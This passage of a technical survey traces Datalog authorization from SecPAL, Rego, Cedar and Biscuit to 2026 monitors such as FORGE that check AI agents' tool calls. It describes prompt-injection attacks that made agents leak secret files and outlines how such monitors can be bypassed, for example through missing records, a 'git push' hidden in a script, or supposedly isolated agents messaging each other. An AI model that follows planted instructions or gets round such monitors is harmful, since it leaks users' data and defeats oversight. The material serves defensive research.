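can(X, read, foo) :- employee(X), workgroup(X, G).
can(bob, read, foo).
employee(alice).
```

An ordinary engine asked who can read `foo` returns only Bob. With abduction it returns three answers:

| Who could read the file | What somebody would have to add |
|---|---|
| Bob | nothing |
| Alice | Alice belongs to some work group |
| anyone | the person is an employee and belongs to some work group |

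The method needs only a modest change to tabling, the technique by which SecPAL's engine stores every question and its answers: each stored answer also carries a list of assumptions. When the engine reaches a condition such as `workgroup(alice, G)`, it looks for matching facts as before, but it also stores the answer "yes, assuming that Alice is in some group G". It merges the lists when it combines answers, and drops an answer if another is at least as general and assumes no more. Becker and Nanz could keep the algorithm fairly simple mainly because their policies are monotonic, so adding facts is the only way to turn a refusal into a grant. If the rule also contained `not suspended(X)`, the engine would have to consider removing facts as well.

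The same reasoning works for SecPAL. Suppose Alice asks the cluster to run `dbgrep` but forgets the token that certifies her as a researcher. Abduction then yields "STS says Alice is a researcher", and the cluster can tell her to get that statement.

Delegation can make the list of answers endless. If anyone who can read a file may let others read it, Alice could get access from someone who has it, or from someone who could get it from someone who has it, and so on, and none of these answers makes another redundant. This hardly matters if the engine shows a user the shortest answers first. For an administrator who wants a complete list, Becker and Nanz suggest capping the number of assumptions, or asking only which kinds of fact would be needed. They also give a test that a program can run on a policy in advance to warn that the search might not finish.

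A complete list helps administrators find mistakes. Becker and Nanz use a small health policy under which patients should not be able to read their own psychiatric records without professional guidance. They ask under what assumptions a patient could read them anyway. In one answer, somebody has classified psychiatry as a non-sensitive subject, which an administrator can rule out. In the other, the patient is a certified psychiatrist who has consented to being treated by herself. The second case may or may not be a bug, but because the list is complete, the administrator knows that the policy has no other loophole.

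Abduction can also help a user prepare a request in advance. Suppose Alice wants to submit a job that will run for days, but doesn't know which machine will eventually need her file. She asks the file server beforehand which credentials that machine would need, and one of its answers is a chain in which she delegates to someone who delegates to the machine. She signs the first link for the cluster's scheduler, and the scheduler signs the second when it picks a machine. Becker, Mackay and Dillaway, in *Abductive Authorization Credential Gathering*, developed this idea into an algorithm that works out which credentials are missing without contacting any other server, so the user's side can then collect them all in one pass.

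Explaining a refusal also reveals part of the policy. Becker and Nanz suggest filtering the explanations through a separate disclosure policy, or marking conditions that the engine must never mention. *Information Flow in Credential Systems* (Becker 2010) describes probing attacks that can uncover any confidential fact in a policy, and explanations would give such an attacker more information.

This shows that better tools were possible, but not that people would have adopted them, because Becker and Nanz had only prototypes and tried them on policies of a few rules.

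### SAFE and the gathering of credentials

Once the missing credential has been identified, the server still has to obtain it. SAFE, Cao and colleagues' system of linked certificates, handles that step. It keeps Datalog as it is, with a Binder-style "says", and wraps it in a scripting language called slang.

SAFE uses scripts because a Datalog query needs all its facts at the start. A script can look up one part of a name, find out who is responsible for the next part, and then fetch that record, which a query can't do. Scripts also create certificates from templates, link them and start the queries. The certificates contain only logic, so participants who run malicious scripts can harm themselves and whoever trusts them, but they can't make anybody else's rules accept more. Scripts also make it easier to share a vocabulary. Li and colleagues had published specifications for role names, whereas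 participants in SAFE can run the same scripts.

By convention, whoever receives a credential links it into a set of their own, and whoever issues one links it to the set that supports their authority to issue it. Suppose the owner of a project lets Alice use it and pass on that right, and Alice lets Bob use it. Bob's credential links to Alice's set, which links to the owner's grant. Bob sends the server one link, which the server can follow to everything it needs for the proof.

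Performance depends heavily on which credentials people link. Cao and colleagues simulated a research network with a million users and 500,000 delegations. When everyone kept all their credentials in a single set, a server had to load up to 192 sets for 95% of requests. Linking only the relevant credentials reduced that to 36 and took a change of 19 lines in the scripts. Irrelevant delegations can also make the engine pursue proofs that fail. In another test, proof time grew exponentially with the length of the delegation chain when such delegations were present, and linearly when the links left them out.

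SAFE is slower to withdraw rights than to grant them. A server keeps copies of certificates until they expire. If a query fails, the server fetches fresh copies and tries again, so a new credential takes effect quickly. If a query succeeds on an outdated copy, the server doesn't fetch a fresh one, so a dismissed employee may get in until the copy expires. By the standard of Lampson and colleagues, the system should fail by denying access instead.

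The four applications Cao and colleagues tested were compact, and the largest, for the research network, took 293 lines of script. *SAFE*, a dissertation on the same system, adds a service for joint analysis of sensitive data. But researchers wrote all of these applications and generated the requests artificially. The work is good evidence that the problem of gathering credentials can be solved, but not that this problem kept users away.

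### One administrator may be enough

XACML fits the usability conjecture poorly, because companies evidently adopted it despite its awkward notation. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) note in *Cedar* that XACML's XML can be hard to read, and SecPAL's designers had made the same complaint. Yet Cao and colleagues describe XACML as common in industry and equal to Datalog in expressive power.

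Systems for establishing trust between organisations also reached production. Secure DNS and website certificates both depend on chains of signed statements, but each has its own format and fixed rules, and even Cao and colleagues don't expect anyone to rebuild them in logic.

Companies did adopt the separation of policy from program. Cutler and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a to-do list application whose code checks whether the requester is an administrator, the owner, a reader or an editor. A programmer can easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, an auditor has to read the program to find out who has access, and every new role requires code changes in several places. A single company can solve these problems with an engine that has its own policy language, without any signed statements from outside.

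Rego, Zanzibar and Cedar all work this way, and Cutler and colleagues put them in a different class from Cassandra, RT and SD3, which accept certificates from many parties. Lack of demand therefore seems to explain the low adoption better than poor usability does. This is an inference from which products spread, and the two explanations overlap, because a company that could have used outside credentials may have found them too much trouble and settled for its own directory.

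### Rego

Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is an open-source engine that applications ask for decisions. Its language, Rego, is the most direct descendant of Datalog among the widely used systems. OPA's developers describe it as an extension of Datalog to structured documents such as JSON, the format in which most web services exchange data. Two rules for the to-do application, adapted to Rego's current syntax, look like this:

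```
allow if input.resource.owner == input.principal

allow if {
    some group in input.resource.writers
    group in graph.reachable(data.groups, [input.principal])
}
```

The first rule admits a list's owner. The second admits anyone who belongs, directly or through other groups, to a group that may write to the list. As in Datalog, rules with the same head are alternatives.

Rego rejects recursive rules, so a policy can't define nested groups with the two-line recursive definition that Datalog uses and has to call the library function `graph.reachable` instead. The restriction makes sense because Rego's built-in functions can create new strings and numbers, so a recursive rule could go on producing values forever, like the program that counts with two subtractions. The library function only walks through a given graph and always finishes.

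Rego also has no "says", so it doesn't track who issued a rule, although an application can verify a signed token and pass its contents to the policy. `allow` has no built-in meaning and is a name that the application looks for by convention. Cutler and colleagues see both benefits and drawbacks in this freedom, since each policy author invents a way to combine permissions and denials, which later readers must work out.

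Cutler and colleagues, who designed Cedar, also measured how long each decision takes. In a model of shared documents and folders, Rego's median time per decision rose from 76 to 676 microseconds as the number of users, groups, documents and folders went from 5 to 50 each. Cedar's rose from 4 to 5 microseconds. They note that Rego scales much better if the application works out all group memberships beforehand. Few users would notice the difference in a single request, but it adds up in a busy service that makes many decisions.

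### Zanzibar

Google's Zanzibar stores permissions for many of the company's products in one service. It describes access entirely through relations between users and objects. OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on it, declares them like this:

```
type doc
  relations
    define owner: [user]
    define parent: [folder]
    define viewer: [user, user:*, group#member]
    define can_read: viewer or owner or viewer from parent
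```

This is close to RT0 with documents in place of principals. Naming Alice as a viewer of a document corresponds to RT0's member credential. Naming `group#member`, the members of some group, corresponds to an inclusion. And `viewer from parent` is a linked role:

```
can_read(D, Z) :- parent(D, F), viewer(F, Z).
```

In Zanzibar, a rule can let anyone who can view a folder read the documents in it. If folders inherit viewers from their parent folders, the definition of a folder's viewers is recursive. Zanzibar therefore kept Datalog's recursion, which Rego does not allow.

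Zanzibar dropped most other features of these languages. According to Cutler and colleagues, it doesn't support rules about attributes, such as a date or an amount of money. It also doesn't need certificates, because Google's own service holds all the relations. For the same reason, a search can't get stuck for lack of a credential held by the accrediting board.

Zanzibar's designers were more worried about outdated copies of permissions, since the service runs in data centres around the world. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder and then puts a new document into it. A server that still has the old list of viewers would show Bob the new document. Zanzibar therefore lets an application store a marker with each version of a document, and a later check must use permissions at least as recent as the marker. The marker protects new content from old permissions without requiring the latest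 data for every request. This resembles DeTreville's idea of a rule that specifies how fresh its evidence must be.

### A Cedar policy

Cedar, which Amazon Web Services uses in its own products and has released as open source, drops even more of Datalog. This policy lets people see a to-do list if they are among its readers or editors:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"GetList",
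    resource)
when {
    principal in resource.readers ||
    principal in resource.editors
};
```

A Cedar policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`. The part in parentheses specifies which requests the policy covers, and `when` adds conditions. Cedar refuses a request unless some `permit` policy applies, and any `forbid` policy that applies overrides every `permit`.

The policy contains no recursion. Its `in` operator tests membership at any depth by looking in the data, where the application records the groups above each user. If Andrew shares his list with the team of interns, the application adds that team to the list's readers. Aaron, an intern, can then open the list under the same policy. Cedar has no general loops, and policy authors can't define their own predicates.

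Cutler and colleagues accepted these limits because they wanted to analyse policies automatically. Deciding one request is easy in Datalog, but no algorithm can decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, so it is impossible in general to compare two versions of a policy for every possible request and set of data. A Cedar policy is a single finite expression, and the example above can depend on only four things: the principal, the list, its readers and its editors. Cedar's *symbolic compiler* translates such expressions into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds a request that one version allows and the other refuses, it returns that request as a counterexample. If it finds none, the versions are equivalent.

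Group membership complicated this analysis. A solver with no rules about groups could consider a case where team A is inside team B and B is inside A, and so report a difference that could never occur. A general rule against such cycles would have to cover all teams, which would make the problem undecidable again. Cedar's designers instead stated the rule separately for each of the few entities that the expression mentions, and proved that this is enough.

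In one example, a policy lets all users create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Someone merges the two into a single permission that excludes interns, meaning to stop them only from creating lists. The solver finds that Aaron, an intern, can no longer see his own lists either. Such checks on complete sets of policies took 75 milliseconds on average.

Cedar's simplicity also made it practical to prove things about the evaluator. Cutler and colleagues modeled it in Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs. They proved that prohibitions always override permissions, that nobody gets access without an explicit permission, and that the engine's index never skips a policy that applies. Skipping a prohibition could let somebody in. The engine that customers run is a separate program written in Rust. To check that it agrees with the model, the developers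 run both on large numbers of random policies and requests and compare the answers. This testing had exposed nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. SD3 got a similar assurance by checking a proof of every answer. Cedar avoids that extra work at run time, but a bug that no random test triggers could survive.

None of these proofs covers missing data. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that if a policy causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores it. Consider a ban on suspended users:

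```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { principal.suspended };
```

If the application fails to supply Bob's record, `principal.suspended` causes an error, Cedar ignores the ban, and Bob can create a list under the policy that lets everyone do so. Cedar has a validator that makes authors test whether an optional attribute exists before they use it. But if the author simply writes `principal has suspended && principal.suspended`, the condition is false when the record is missing, and Bob still gets in. The safe version turns the condition around:

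```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { principal has suspended &&
         principal.suspended == false };
```

Now Bob is denied access if his record is missing. In Cedar, the policy author still has to choose between checking for "not suspended" and checking for "in good standing".

Cedar has no signed policies and no delegation between organisations. Cutler and colleagues mention decentralised trust as an interesting extension to explore.

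### Biscuit

Biscuit, a token format first developed at the French hosting company Clever Cloud, kept the signed logic that the other three dropped. A service issues a token that contains Datalog facts, signed with the service's key:

```
user("alice");
right("/reports/q3", "read");
right("/reports/q3", "write");
```

When Alice presents the token, the server adds facts about her request and applies its own policy:

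```
resource("/reports/q3");
operation("read");

allow if resource($r), operation($op), right($r, $op);
```

Suppose Alice wants a script to read the report for her but doesn't want it to change anything. She can add a *block* to the token herself, without contacting the service:

```
check if operation("read");
check if time($t), $t < 2025-12-31T00:00:00Z;
```

A server accepts a token only if every check in every block succeeds, so the script can read until the end of the year but cannot write. The script can add further checks in the same way before handing the token to another program. This is attenuation, as in KeyNote, and later proposals for AI agents' credentials built on it.

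The added block can't widen Alice's rights because, by default, the server's policy uses only facts from the server and the original block. If she wrote `right("/payroll", "read")` into the added block, only that block's checks could use it.

The script must also be unable to remove Alice's checks. In Binder, withholding a certificate never gains the requester anything, but removing a block from this token would. Biscuit prevents this with a chain of keys. Each block contains a new public key, and only the matching private key can sign the next block. The token carries the latest private key, so whoever holds the token can add a block to the end. To remove Alice's block and continue from the original token, the script would need the private key she used to sign her block, which she doesn't pass on. Her checks don't restrict the script if it also has the original token.

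Biscuit's designers wanted to improve on macaroons, an earlier token format from Google that also lets holders add restrictions. A server that verifies a macaroon needs the secret key that created it, so it could also create new ones. Biscuit uses public-key signatures, so a server can verify tokens without being able to issue them.

In its basic form, all authority in a Biscuit comes from the one service that issued it. A bookshop couldn't use it to accept student IDs from universities it has never heard of. Later versions allow an outside party to sign a block, which a policy can rely on if it names that party's key:

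```
allow if student($u) trusting ed25519/a1b2...;
```

This has the same effect as Binder's rule for importing a statement from a known key. But the policy's author has to write the key into the policy, whereas a policy in Binder or RT could also accept the key of any university that an accrediting board had certified.

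## 2026: Datalog rules on agents' tool calls

Most of the systems described so far authorize requests based on who is asking, which credentials they have and what they want to do. This is often not enough for an AI agent. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but still do harm by emailing the file to a stranger because it followed instructions in a document it had read. To catch this, a monitor needs a record of what the agent had read before it proposed the email.

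FORGE, a system built by Palumbo and colleagues, records which events in an agent's run may have influenced which others, and evaluates Datalog rules over that record before each tool call. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a competing monitor, notes that FORGE first circulated under the name PCAS.

### An untrusted agent and a trusted record

FORGE assumes nothing about how the agent behaves. Planted instructions may have taken it over, or it may reason badly, and it can propose any call. The monitor, the policy engine, the software that keeps the record and the machine they run on must all be trustworthy.

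To connect FORGE to an agent, Palumbo and colleagues wrap the functions that the agent's framework uses to start tools. They also wrap two common libraries for web requests, so that code inside a tool can't use them to contact a website without the monitor's approval.

The record is a graph whose nodes are events, such as a user's message, a tool's result or a message from one agent to another. An edge means that the earlier event may have influenced the later one. When a language model writes a message, FORGE draws an edge from everything in the model's input to that message. This overstates the influence, since most of the input may not have affected the message, but nobody can reliably tell which parts did.

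When an agent proposes a tool call, FORGE handles it in four steps:

1. The wrapper intercepts the call, notes which message led to it, and passes both to the monitor with evidence of the agent's identity.
2. The policy engine verifies the identity and waits until its copy of the graph includes everything that led to the call.
3. It evaluates the policy over the call's *backward slice*, which consists of all events from which a path of edges leads to the call.
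4. If the policy authorizes the call, the tool runs and its result becomes a new event. If not, the agent receives the reason, often with a suggestion, and can try something else.

Policy authors write rules for two predicates, `allow` and `deny`, and a built-in rule combines them:

```
authorized(A) :-
    action(A), authenticated(E), allow(A), not deny(A).
```

This is deny-overrides, as in Cedar.

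### An email with two sources

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a document from XYZ Corp with her own company's merger plans. The agent opens both files at once. The document contains a planted instruction to send the plans to an address at XYZ Corp, and the agent writes a message, `msg`, that proposes this email. The record then contains these facts:

```
edge(doc, msg).      untrusted(doc).
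edge(plans, msg).    secret(plans).
edge(msg, email).    external_email(email).
```

A policy against such leaks, simplified from Palumbo and colleagues' version, could look like this:

```
depends(X, Y) :- edge(Y, X).
depends(X, Y) :- depends(X, Z), edge(Y, Z).

tainted(A)    :- depends(A, D), untrusted(D).
has_secret(A) :- depends(A, D), secret(D).

allow(A) :- external_email(A).
deny(A)  :- external_email(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
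```

The engine derives the denial as follows:

| Derived fact | Reason |
|---|---|
| `depends(email, msg)` | there is a direct edge |
| `depends(email, doc)`, `depends(email, plans)` | both files have edges to `msg` |
| `tainted(email)` | the document is untrusted |
| `has_secret(email)` | the plans are secret |
| `deny(email)` | the email goes outside the company and has both properties |

It also derives `allow(email)`, but the denial takes precedence and the email doesn't go out.

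The rule checks only the sources that influenced the email, so it would also block a harmless "thank you" to XYZ Corp. It would permit a real leak if the agent had read the plans but nothing untrusted, because it protects against manipulation and not against the agent's own mistakes.

The second rule for `depends` is recursive because influence can pass through any number of messages and agents. Rego's library function for reachability would be enough for this policy, but Palumbo and colleagues chose a language with general recursion because some policies need to follow only certain paths. For example, a policy might count an approval only if the same agent obtained it in the same session.

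### What enforcement prevented

Newer models have since replaced all those used in the experiments, the oldest of which is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The monitor blocks calls based on the rules and the record, regardless of the model's age. But a newer model might follow fewer planted instructions and recover better when the monitor refuses a call.

In the data exfiltration test, which resembles the example, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini could list and read files at four levels of secrecy and send email. The user asked it to summarise XYZ Corp's conflicts of interest. According to a fake "system update" at the end of the relevant file, the head of security had approved sending the top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. Without enforcement, the agent sent the plans in all five trials, despite instructions in its prompt not to send out confidential data.

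Palumbo and colleagues then ran five trials with each of three policies, and the plans never leaked. Under a rule like the one above, the monitor blocked six attempts to email them. The other two policies used classical secrecy levels, under which an agent may not read above its clearance or send information to someone with a lower clearance. With a top-secret clearance, the agent read the plans, but all nine of its attempts to send them failed. With a lower clearance, it never saw them. In every trial, the agent also completed a legitimate task, sending a colleague a summary of a quarterly report. The test is small and uses only one attack text, so it mainly confirms that the rules work as intended.

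In another experiment, five GPT-4.1 agents looked for evidence that a class of drugs causes or prevents some outcome. One of them queried the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. The policy allowed a query only if the user had the right role and approval had been obtained in the current session. In 15 trials without enforcement, the agents made 40 queries without approval. With enforcement they made none, and they answered all 15 questions correctly either way. The approval was something of a formality, since the refusal message told the agent to repeat its registration call until it succeeded. The experiment shows that the agents can follow a required procedure after a refusal.

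### Customer service

Enforcement can also help an agent do its job. In the τ²-Bench benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written company policy. Palumbo and colleagues turned each policy into several dozen Datalog rules, mostly by hand, though they also tested automatic translation. They ran all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents' prompts included the written policy in every trial.

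| Tasks | Success without enforcement | Success with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The newer figures are much more modest than those in the earlier PCAS version, which reported a jump from 48% to 93% on this benchmark. GPT-5.2 gained most on the airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%. Gemini's score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, but this was probably chance, because it fell slightly more on the tasks where the monitor blocked nothing.

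The gains came from tasks in which the monitor blocked at least one call. Palumbo and colleagues separated these from the rest for each model. On the airline tasks with blocked calls, average success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% with enforcement. On the other airline tasks, it was 84.8% with and without enforcement. A typical blocked call would have canceled a reservation that wasn't eligible or added bags that the customer hadn't requested. If such a call runs, it changes the airline's database and can make the task impossible to complete, whereas blocking it gives the agent another chance.

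*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that checks before tool calls can raise task success. Its checks were small Python functions that looked at a call's arguments and the database, so the benefit doesn't depend on Datalog or on a record of influences.

The benchmark scores the outcome of a task, so it misses many violations along the way. In 17 of the retail trials without enforcement, agents looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. The Datalog policies have gaps too, and the guarantee covers only the parts of the company's policy that somebody has written as rules. Both written policies allow only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog rules don't enforce this. With or without FORGE, agents made several calls at once in about a third of the airline turns that used tools.

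### The cost of stopping planted instructions

AgentDojo is a benchmark of planted instructions in banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Palumbo and colleagues used it to compare policies, with the 2024 version of GPT-4o as the agent. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times each. The table shows the results when the agent's software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with the benchmark:

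| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The tool filter has a language model choose in advance which tools the task needs. The information-flow policy comes from FIDES, another system for securing agents. This policy blocks every call with consequences once an agent has read anything untrusted. An agent that must read an invoice before paying it therefore cannot pay it, which explains why the policy prevents most ordinary tasks.

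Palumbo and colleagues' provenance policy checks where the individual arguments of a call came from. One of its rules, with names shortened, is

```
deny(A) :-
    sends_out(A), tainted(A), destination(A, V), not anchored(V).
```

A destination is *anchored* if it appears in the user's request or in the system operator's records. If the user named the account to pay, the agent can pay it even after reading an untrusted invoice. Other rules require that the user asked for the type of action, such as a deletion, and that the call has the right target.

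With this policy, attack success falls from 14.1% to 0.9%, but that figure includes attempts that the monitor blocked, and only 0.2% of attacks achieved their aim. The agent also completes 21 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. The tool filter reduces task completion by about half as much and still stops most attacks, although it depends on a model's judgement. The stricter policy may be worth the lost tasks for an agent that moves money, but many users of an office assistant would probably switch it off.

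Evaluating the rules takes very little time. With 32 agents running at once on airline tasks, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agent's program. In the customer service tests, average running time changed by less than 7% and average cost by less than 4%. Most of the delay comes from agents retrying after a refusal. Under the policy like the one in the example, a run in the exfiltration test took 11.1 seconds instead of 5.3.

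### When a missing fact lets an action through

Binder and RT have no negation in their rules, so a missing statement can only lead to a refusal. Soutei's only negation is `neq`, and Becker and colleagues confined SecPAL's "not" to queries. Palumbo and colleagues overlook these important differences when they place FORGE in a tradition of Datalog with stratified negation, alongside Cassandra, Binder, SecPAL, DKAL and Soutei.

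FORGE's denial rules can reverse this. Suppose the recorder fails to store one fact from the email example, `edge(doc, msg)`. In the stored facts, the email still depends on the plans but no longer on the document. The engine can't derive `tainted(email)`, so it can't derive `deny(email)`. It still derives `allow(email)`, and the merger plans go to XYZ Corp.

Whether a missing fact is dangerous depends on its role in the rule:

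| Rule | Missing fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| allow a query if someone approved it | the approval | query blocked |
| deny a booking if the customer has *not* confirmed it | the confirmation | booking blocked |
| deny an email if an untrusted document influenced it | the influence | email sent |

A single policy can fail in both directions. Palumbo and colleagues also connected FORGE to a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor, with rules that stop the agent from publishing code before a security scanner has checked it. In simplified form, they read:

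```
covered(E)   :- edit(E), passed_scan(S), depends(S, E).
uncovered(E) :- edit(E), not covered(E).
deny(A)      :- push(A), uncovered(E).
```

A scan covers an edit only if it depends on the edit, so the agent can't scan the code first and change it afterwards. In one demonstration, the agent wrote a search function that would have let attackers insert their own database commands. The monitor blocked the agent from publishing the code. The agent then ran the scanner, which found the flaw, and the agent fixed it.

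If a successful scan is missing from the record, the agent has to scan again, but if an edit is missing, the agent can push unscanned code. The policy also identifies a push by the words `git push` in a command, so an agent could apparently bypass the rule by putting the command in a script and running it.

Such rules need care because a rule that denies calls can fail to apply when information is missing, as two examples from the other policies show. The provenance rule above checks every destination in a call, but if the agent leaves a destination field empty, there is no value to check and the rule never applies. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added another rule that denies such calls. In the shop's policy, one rule denies a refund or charge to a payment method other than the original, unless the policy allows an alternative. If the agent has never looked up the order, the record doesn't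 contain the original method and the rule can't apply, so another rule denies any change to an order that the agent hasn't looked up.

The email rule is harder to repair this way because it would have to require proof that nothing untrusted influenced the email, and no single fact can prove that. RT's designers had the same problem with proving that Alice is *not* a student. A monitor can prove a negative like this only if its record is complete.

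Denial rules are still reasonable here because the agent doesn't supply the facts. In trust management, the requester brings the credentials and may deliberately leave one out, whereas in FORGE trusted software records the facts. The monitor in *NOMOS* also uses facts from users' messages and actual tool results, and ignores the model's own claims. Cassandra likewise counted denials only on the local server.

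Although the agent doesn't keep the record, its actions add facts to it, and extra facts can be as dangerous as missing ones. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete her largest file. The provenance policy allows the deletion if the agent has named the largest file in a directory listing. After deleting that file, the agent could request a new listing, in which another file is the largest, and delete that one too. Palumbo and colleagues prevent this with a rule that denies the deletion if any listing in the record shows a different file as the largest.

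### Complete mediation and faithful observation

FORGE's guarantee that no forbidden action will run depends on two assumptions. *Complete mediation* means every action passes through the monitor. *Faithful observation* means the record contains the events and influences that matter for the decision.

Mediation is the easier of the two to check, because an engineer can list the routes by which an agent can act. FORGE doesn't cover an agent's program that bypasses the wrapped libraries and opens a raw network connection. It also didn't check the agent's final answer to the user in the AgentDojo tests. One attack there tried to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, which requires no tool call. With the provenance policy and the repeated request, ten of the 4,745 attacks succeeded, all of this kind.

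A monitor can also miss events in less visible ways. If a wrapped function starts several tasks at once and one of them sends a message that no wrapper catches, the monitor may decide before that message is in the graph. This is the omitted dependency from the email example, and it can happen without an attacker. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules about call sequences on two benchmarks and concluded that the value of such checks depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express.

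Information can also pass through shared memory without being recorded. In OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents, one agent can talk to a user's manager, clients and project team through different channels while using the same memory. Something the user said in private about her health could then come up when her manager asks for a meeting. Palumbo and colleagues split such an agent into four, with separate files, that can exchange information only through a tool that the monitor checks. This removes paths that the record would have missed.

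Separating agents helps only if they are actually isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through a shared software repository. A record that assumed they were isolated would have missed how they influenced one another.

### Facts that are only probably true

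Even a complete record may contain uncertain facts. In the OpenClaw deployment, one rule says that an answer to the manager may state when the user is free but not why she is busy. FORGE uses a language model to check whether the answer gives reasons. In one demonstration, FORGE blocked a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments and a dinner with parents, and the agent tried again with only the free and busy times. But the model may miss a cleverly worded reason, and FORGE's rules treat its output as simply true or false.

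Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, keep the uncertainty and calculate the probability that an action violates the policy. In their example of what a yes-or-no verdict can miss, an agent is about to send an outside service text that depends on two messages. A classifier assigns a 45% probability that the first message contains confidential information and a 25% probability that the second does. If the monitor counts a message as confidential only above 50%, it ignores both and allows the call. The probability that at least one is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

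How the uncertain facts are related therefore matters. In a longer example, an agent removes sensitive data from file `a`, combines the result with file `b`, and sends the combined file to a supplier:

```
0.9 :: sensitive(a).
0.2 :: sensitive(b).
0.1 :: redaction_fails.

sensitive(out) :- sensitive(a), redaction_fails.
sensitive(out) :- sensitive(b).
```

The numbers are the probabilities of the facts. Most earlier versions of Datalog with probabilities assume that such facts are independent. Under that assumption, file `a` contributes sensitive data with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability for the combined file is

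$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272.$$

But the redaction tool may fail on the kind of data that `a` contains. The probability that `a` is sensitive *and* redaction fails can then be as high as 0.1, the smaller of the two probabilities. If this never happens when `b` is sensitive, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop the file under this worst-case calculation but send it if it assumed independence. The difference can be much larger if an agent runs the same redaction tool twice. Assuming independence squares the probability of failure, but the tool will probably miss the same thing both times.

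An exact calculation of the worst case has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. This turns the calculation into a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time. They prove that the result is never lower than the true worst case, so the approximation may block tool calls that the exact calculation would allow, but not the reverse.

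They tested the method on recorded sequences of commands and tool calls from two benchmarks, Intercode and ATBench, with randomly chosen probabilities. At a risk limit of 50%, the best yes-or-no threshold caught 70% of the violations in Intercode and 95% in ATBench. The new method caught all of them, but this follows from the proof, because a violation here meant that the exact worst case exceeded the limit. The more informative result is that at least 98% of what it blocked was a violation, at every limit they tried. They left out the more complex sequences because they couldn't compute the exact answer for them. A decision took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, which is far longer than FORGE takes to evaluate ordinary rules but still practical for many tool calls.

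Longer runs are a problem for this approach. As an agent combines more files whose relationships are unknown, the worst-case risk can approach 100% even if each file is probably harmless, and the monitor would then block everything. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers can't influence when a detector or redaction tool fails, which is doubtful if an attacker can choose the wording of a document. The calculation uses only facts that are in the record, so if the dependency between the XYZ document and the email is missing, the document adds nothing to the calculated risk.

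## 2025–2026: Delegation from users to agents and between agents

FORGE's rules depend on which user an agent is working for, which is harder to determine when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose Maya asks her assistant to book a trip to Lisbon. The assistant delegates the flight booking to a second agent, run by another company, which sends a €420 charge to Maya's payment service. The payment service has never dealt with the booking agent, and it has to decide whose authority the charge relies on and what that authority permits.

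### The Lisbon trip in SecPAL

Three assertions cover the case:

```
(1) Pay says Maya can say∞ a can charge Maya up to m
(2) Maya says Assistant can say0 a can charge Maya up to m
        if m <= 600, currentTime() <= 2026-12-11T18:00
(3) Assistant says Booker can charge Maya up to 450
```

The first statement is the payment service's policy. It lets Maya decide who may charge her account, and the ∞ lets her delegate that decision. In the second, she lets her assistant choose, up to €600 and until Friday evening. The 0 means that the assistant can't delegate the choice further. In the third, the assistant chooses the booker.

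An assertion covering *any* amount below €450 would be unsafe in SecPAL, so the assertions contain a limit, and the service's query compares each charge with it:

```
may-charge(a, n):
    Pay says a can charge Maya up to m,
    n <= m
```

When the booker asks for €420 on Thursday, the engine derives:

| Step | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a | Assistant says Booker can charge Maya up to 450 | assertion 3 |
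| b | Maya says Assistant can say0 Booker can charge Maya up to 450 | assertion 2; 450 is below 600 and the deadline has not passed |
| c | Maya says Booker can charge Maya up to 450 | steps a and b |
| d | Pay says Booker can charge Maya up to 450 | assertion 1 and step c |

The charge is below €450, so the service accepts it. On Saturday, step b would fail.

Now the booker passes the job to a reseller and signs "Reseller can charge Maya up to 430". The reseller requests the same €420, and the service refuses. To accept the charge, the service would need a statement from Maya authorizing the reseller. That would have to follow from a statement by the assistant, which has signed nothing about a reseller. The service would still refuse if the assistant had signed "Booker can say0 a can charge Maya up to m", because the assistant's statement about the reseller would then rest on a further delegation,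 which the 0 in Maya's delegation to the assistant rules out.

The policy doesn't count charges, so the booker could take €420 twice.

### Lending one role

Maya's employer, Acme, has given her two roles. She travels for the company, and she also approves the payroll. In SecPAL she would have to list every travel permission her assistant needs. RTD, the part of the RT family for acting in someone else's role, lets her pass on "Maya as `acme.traveller`" with one credential. The assistant passes the role to the booker, and the engine derives

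```
forRole(booker, maya, acme.traveller)
```

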